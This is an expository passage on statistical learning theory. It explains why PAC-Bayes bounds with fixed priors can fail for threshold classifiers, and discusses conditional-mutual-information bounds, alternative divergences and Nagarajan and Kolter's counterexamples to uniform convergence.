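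The proof has to choose a distribution for each algorithm, because no single distribution makes the bound fail for all of them. If the learner knows the input distribution, it can choose in advance about 40 cut-offs that divide the inputs into slices of 2.5% each. One of these cut-offs is nearly right, and a uniform prior over them limits the divergence to ln 40 ≈ 3.7.

The first learner to consider outputs the smallest positive example. When the inputs are spread evenly over N points and the true cut-off is in the middle, its output varies from sample to sample over roughly N/n points. No prior can give much weight to every one of these points, so the average divergence is at least about ln(N/n).

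A learner that draws its cut-off uniformly at random from the gap between two neighbouring examples avoids this on equally spaced points. But suppose the points are 1, 1,000, 1,000,000 and so on. If the gap ends at b, the cut-off falls between b/1,000 and b at least 99.9% of the time, and it then classifies every point as a cut-off at b would. The ranges for different values of b do not overlap, so the divergence again grows like ln(N/n).

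For any algorithm, Livni and Moran use Ramsey theory, the branch of combinatorics concerned with regular patterns inside large structures, to find points on which the algorithm's predictions depend almost entirely on the order and labels of the examples rather than their values. An accurate predictor must label low points positive with probability near 0 and high points with probability near 1. Since the values hardly matter, this probability can change noticeably only at one of the n examples, so at some example it jumps by an amount of order 1/n. If that example is redrawn while the others stay fixed, the jump moves with it, and a single prior cannot be close to the posteriors for most of the jump's possible positions.

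Earlier results covered only learners that output a threshold consistent with the sample. *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) showed that the mutual information for these learners, which is the average divergence from the best distribution-dependent prior, is at least of order (ln ln N)/n². *A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning* (2018) removed the factor of 1/n², improving the lower bound to order ln ln N.

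### What the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that the KL divergence from a fixed prior does not measure the difficulty of every learnable class, so bounding it cannot always prove that a class is learnable. For threshold classifiers, the divergence can be arbitrarily large even though 90 examples are enough. *The unstable formula theorem revisited via algorithms* (2022) shows that the classes without this problem are those with a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on any learner that predicts examples one at a time. This dimension is about log₂ N for N cut-offs, because the adversary can keep halving the range, and it is infinite for cut-offs at all whole numbers. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) derives one direction of this result from Livni and Moran's theorem.

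The published NeurIPS review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) lists two objections: that the theorem concerns a bound far from the tightest, and that classifying single numbers has little practical interest. Livni and Moran replied that Seeger's bound can fail too, and that the result holds for any class that contains the thresholds. Linear classifiers with many inputs are such a class.

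PAC-Bayes bounds remain valid despite the theorem, which applies to distributions built to defeat a given algorithm. Dziugaite and Roy's certificate of 0.161 on MNIST is unaffected. The theorem also requires enormous domains, because its lower limit on the divergence contains the logarithm of N iterated n times. Taking the natural logarithm four times reduces 2⁶⁴ to 0.29, so the theorem gives no information at any sample size for inputs stored as 64-bit numbers. Livni and Moran call the weak dependence on N perhaps the biggest caveat of their result.

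### Other priors and other divergences

Localised priors do not escape. Catoni's local prior depends on the data distribution, which the theorem allows. The normalising constant of its empirical version P_β is at least exp(−β), so

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P_\beta)\ge\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)-\beta.$$

Localisation therefore saves at most β, which has to be below n/2, while the theorem makes KL(Q,P) as large as we like.

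The theorem covers only priors fixed before the sample is drawn, so it does not apply to a prior learned from part of the sample. With 1,000 examples, the learner can choose a cut-off from the first 500 and leave the posterior equal to the prior, which makes the divergence zero. The cut-off typically makes about one mistake on the other 500 examples, giving a PAC-Bayes-kl bound of 0.024, but this is just a held-out test of a finished classifier.

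Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, found a remedy that uses every example for training. Imagine n pairs of examples, with a coin flip for each pair deciding which one goes into the training set. The conditional mutual information (CMI) is the information that the learned predictor gives about the coin flips to someone who already knows all 2n examples:

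$$\mathrm{CMI}=I(\text{predictor};\text{coin flips}\mid\text{all }2n\text{ examples}).$$

The CMI is at most n ln 2 because the coin flip for each of the n pairs contains only one bit, whereas a single real-valued example can contain infinitely many.

The CMI is small for the learner that outputs the smallest positive training example. The smallest positive example among all 2n is in the training set with probability 1/2, and if it is, the learner outputs it. Otherwise the next smallest has at least an even chance of being the output, and the same holds for each later example. Given the 2n examples, the output therefore has an entropy below 2 ln 2 = 1.39 nats for any n and any grid, and the CMI is no larger than this entropy. The ordinary mutual information, by contrast, is infinite for continuous inputs. If a learner makes no training mistakes, its expected true risk is at most CMI/(n ln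 2), which here is below 2/n. For 1,000 examples, this bound is 0.002, and the exact expected error is about 0.001.

The theorem does not apply to bounds based on conditional mutual information (CMI), but these hold only for the average over samples. Markov's inequality turns a bound of 0.002 on the average into a bound of 0.2 at 99% confidence. CMI bounds also depend on the learner. Steinke and Zakynthinou describe a learner that encodes the whole training set in the last digits of its cut-off. Its CMI is close to the maximum and its bound is close to 1, though its true error is as small as that of any other consistent learner. They also proved that every class of VC dimension d has some learner that minimises training error with a CMI of at most d ln n + 2.

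*PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2021) applies the idea to PAC-Bayes bounds that hold with high probability. The prior may depend on all 2n examples, but not on which of them are in the training set. A cut-off can label 2n known points in only 2n + 1 ways, so such a prior can give weight to every labelling. For a suitable learner the divergence is at most d ln(2n), which is 7.6 for thresholds and 1,000 training examples.

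Changing the divergence helps only in some cases. The Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so bounds based on it fail as well. Amit, Moran and colleagues (2022), in *Integral Probability Metrics PAC-Bayes Bounds*, use the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. It never exceeds 1. Their bound on the gap between true and empirical risk is of order

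$$\sqrt{\frac{d\cdot\mathrm{TV}(Q,P)}{n}},$$

where d is the VC dimension, leaving out the terms for the confidence level. This does cover thresholds, but only because the proof assumes uniform convergence: with high probability, the true and empirical risks are close for every classifier in the class at once. When Q is far from P, as on the hard distributions, the bound reduces to the classical VC bound and the prior contributes nothing.

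### Where uniform convergence fails too

Uniform convergence gives a generalisation bound for thresholds, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound fails because of its KL divergence term. But Nagarajan and Kolter constructed other learning problems in which uniform convergence fails, although the learned classifier predicts well. They started from experiments on MNIST with one example per SGD step. As the training set size n increased, the test error fell, but the spectral-norm bounds of Neyshabur and colleagues and of Bartlett and colleagues grew at least as fast as n^0.68.

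In the simplest construction, a few coordinates of each input encode the label and many more contain Gaussian noise. A linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step per example. On a new example with label y = ±1, the informative coordinates contribute 4y to the score. With 1,000 training examples and a million noise coordinates, the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1, so the classifier is almost always right. But on a training example, the noise coordinates contribute about 32y, because the weights contain a copy of that example's noise.

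Reversing the noise in every training example while keeping the labels changes the scores to about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets every altered example wrong. But Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the altered set is as probable as the original. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small fraction of samples, but it cannot exclude the altered version of nearly every sample. It must therefore allow for a classifier with a true error near 0 and an empirical error of 1, which makes the bound nearly vacuous. This holds even if the class contains only classifiers that the algorithm learns and that have a small true error.

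Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a ReLU network trained to separate two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. They moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all the altered points, although its test error fell with more training data.

The argument applies to PAC-Bayes bounds because the binary kl limits the gap between the two risks in both directions. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound holds for all posteriors at once, so with high probability it holds on the altered set for the posterior Q learned from the original one. If Q misclassifies the whole altered set and has true risk R, then K is at least kl(1, R) = ln(1/R). If Q also makes no mistakes on the original sample, the bound computed there is 1 − e^−K, which is at least 1 − R. A predictor with a true risk of 0.01 therefore has a bound of at least 0.99, under any prior fixed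 before the sample.

A posterior Q that ignores the noise coordinates can avoid this. It classifies the altered set correctly, and its divergence from a prior that also ignores them can be small. But the certificate then applies to a modified classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that the noise, compression or extra optimisation behind existing network certificates works in this way. For the original classifier, they considered the two standard ways of turning a bound for a noisy network into one for a fixed network. The margin method of Neyshabur and colleagues gives a nearly vacuous bound here. The other method adds the changes in training and true error caused by the noise, and they proved only that its bound is at least about 0.22.

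They did not rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. Negrea and colleagues replied that uniform convergence can also explain unregularised classifiers indirectly, through a stand-in predictor from a class on which the true and empirical risks stay close. In the linear example, removing the noise weights gives such a stand-in, and the known distribution of the noise implies that the original classifier does about as well as the stand-in on new data.
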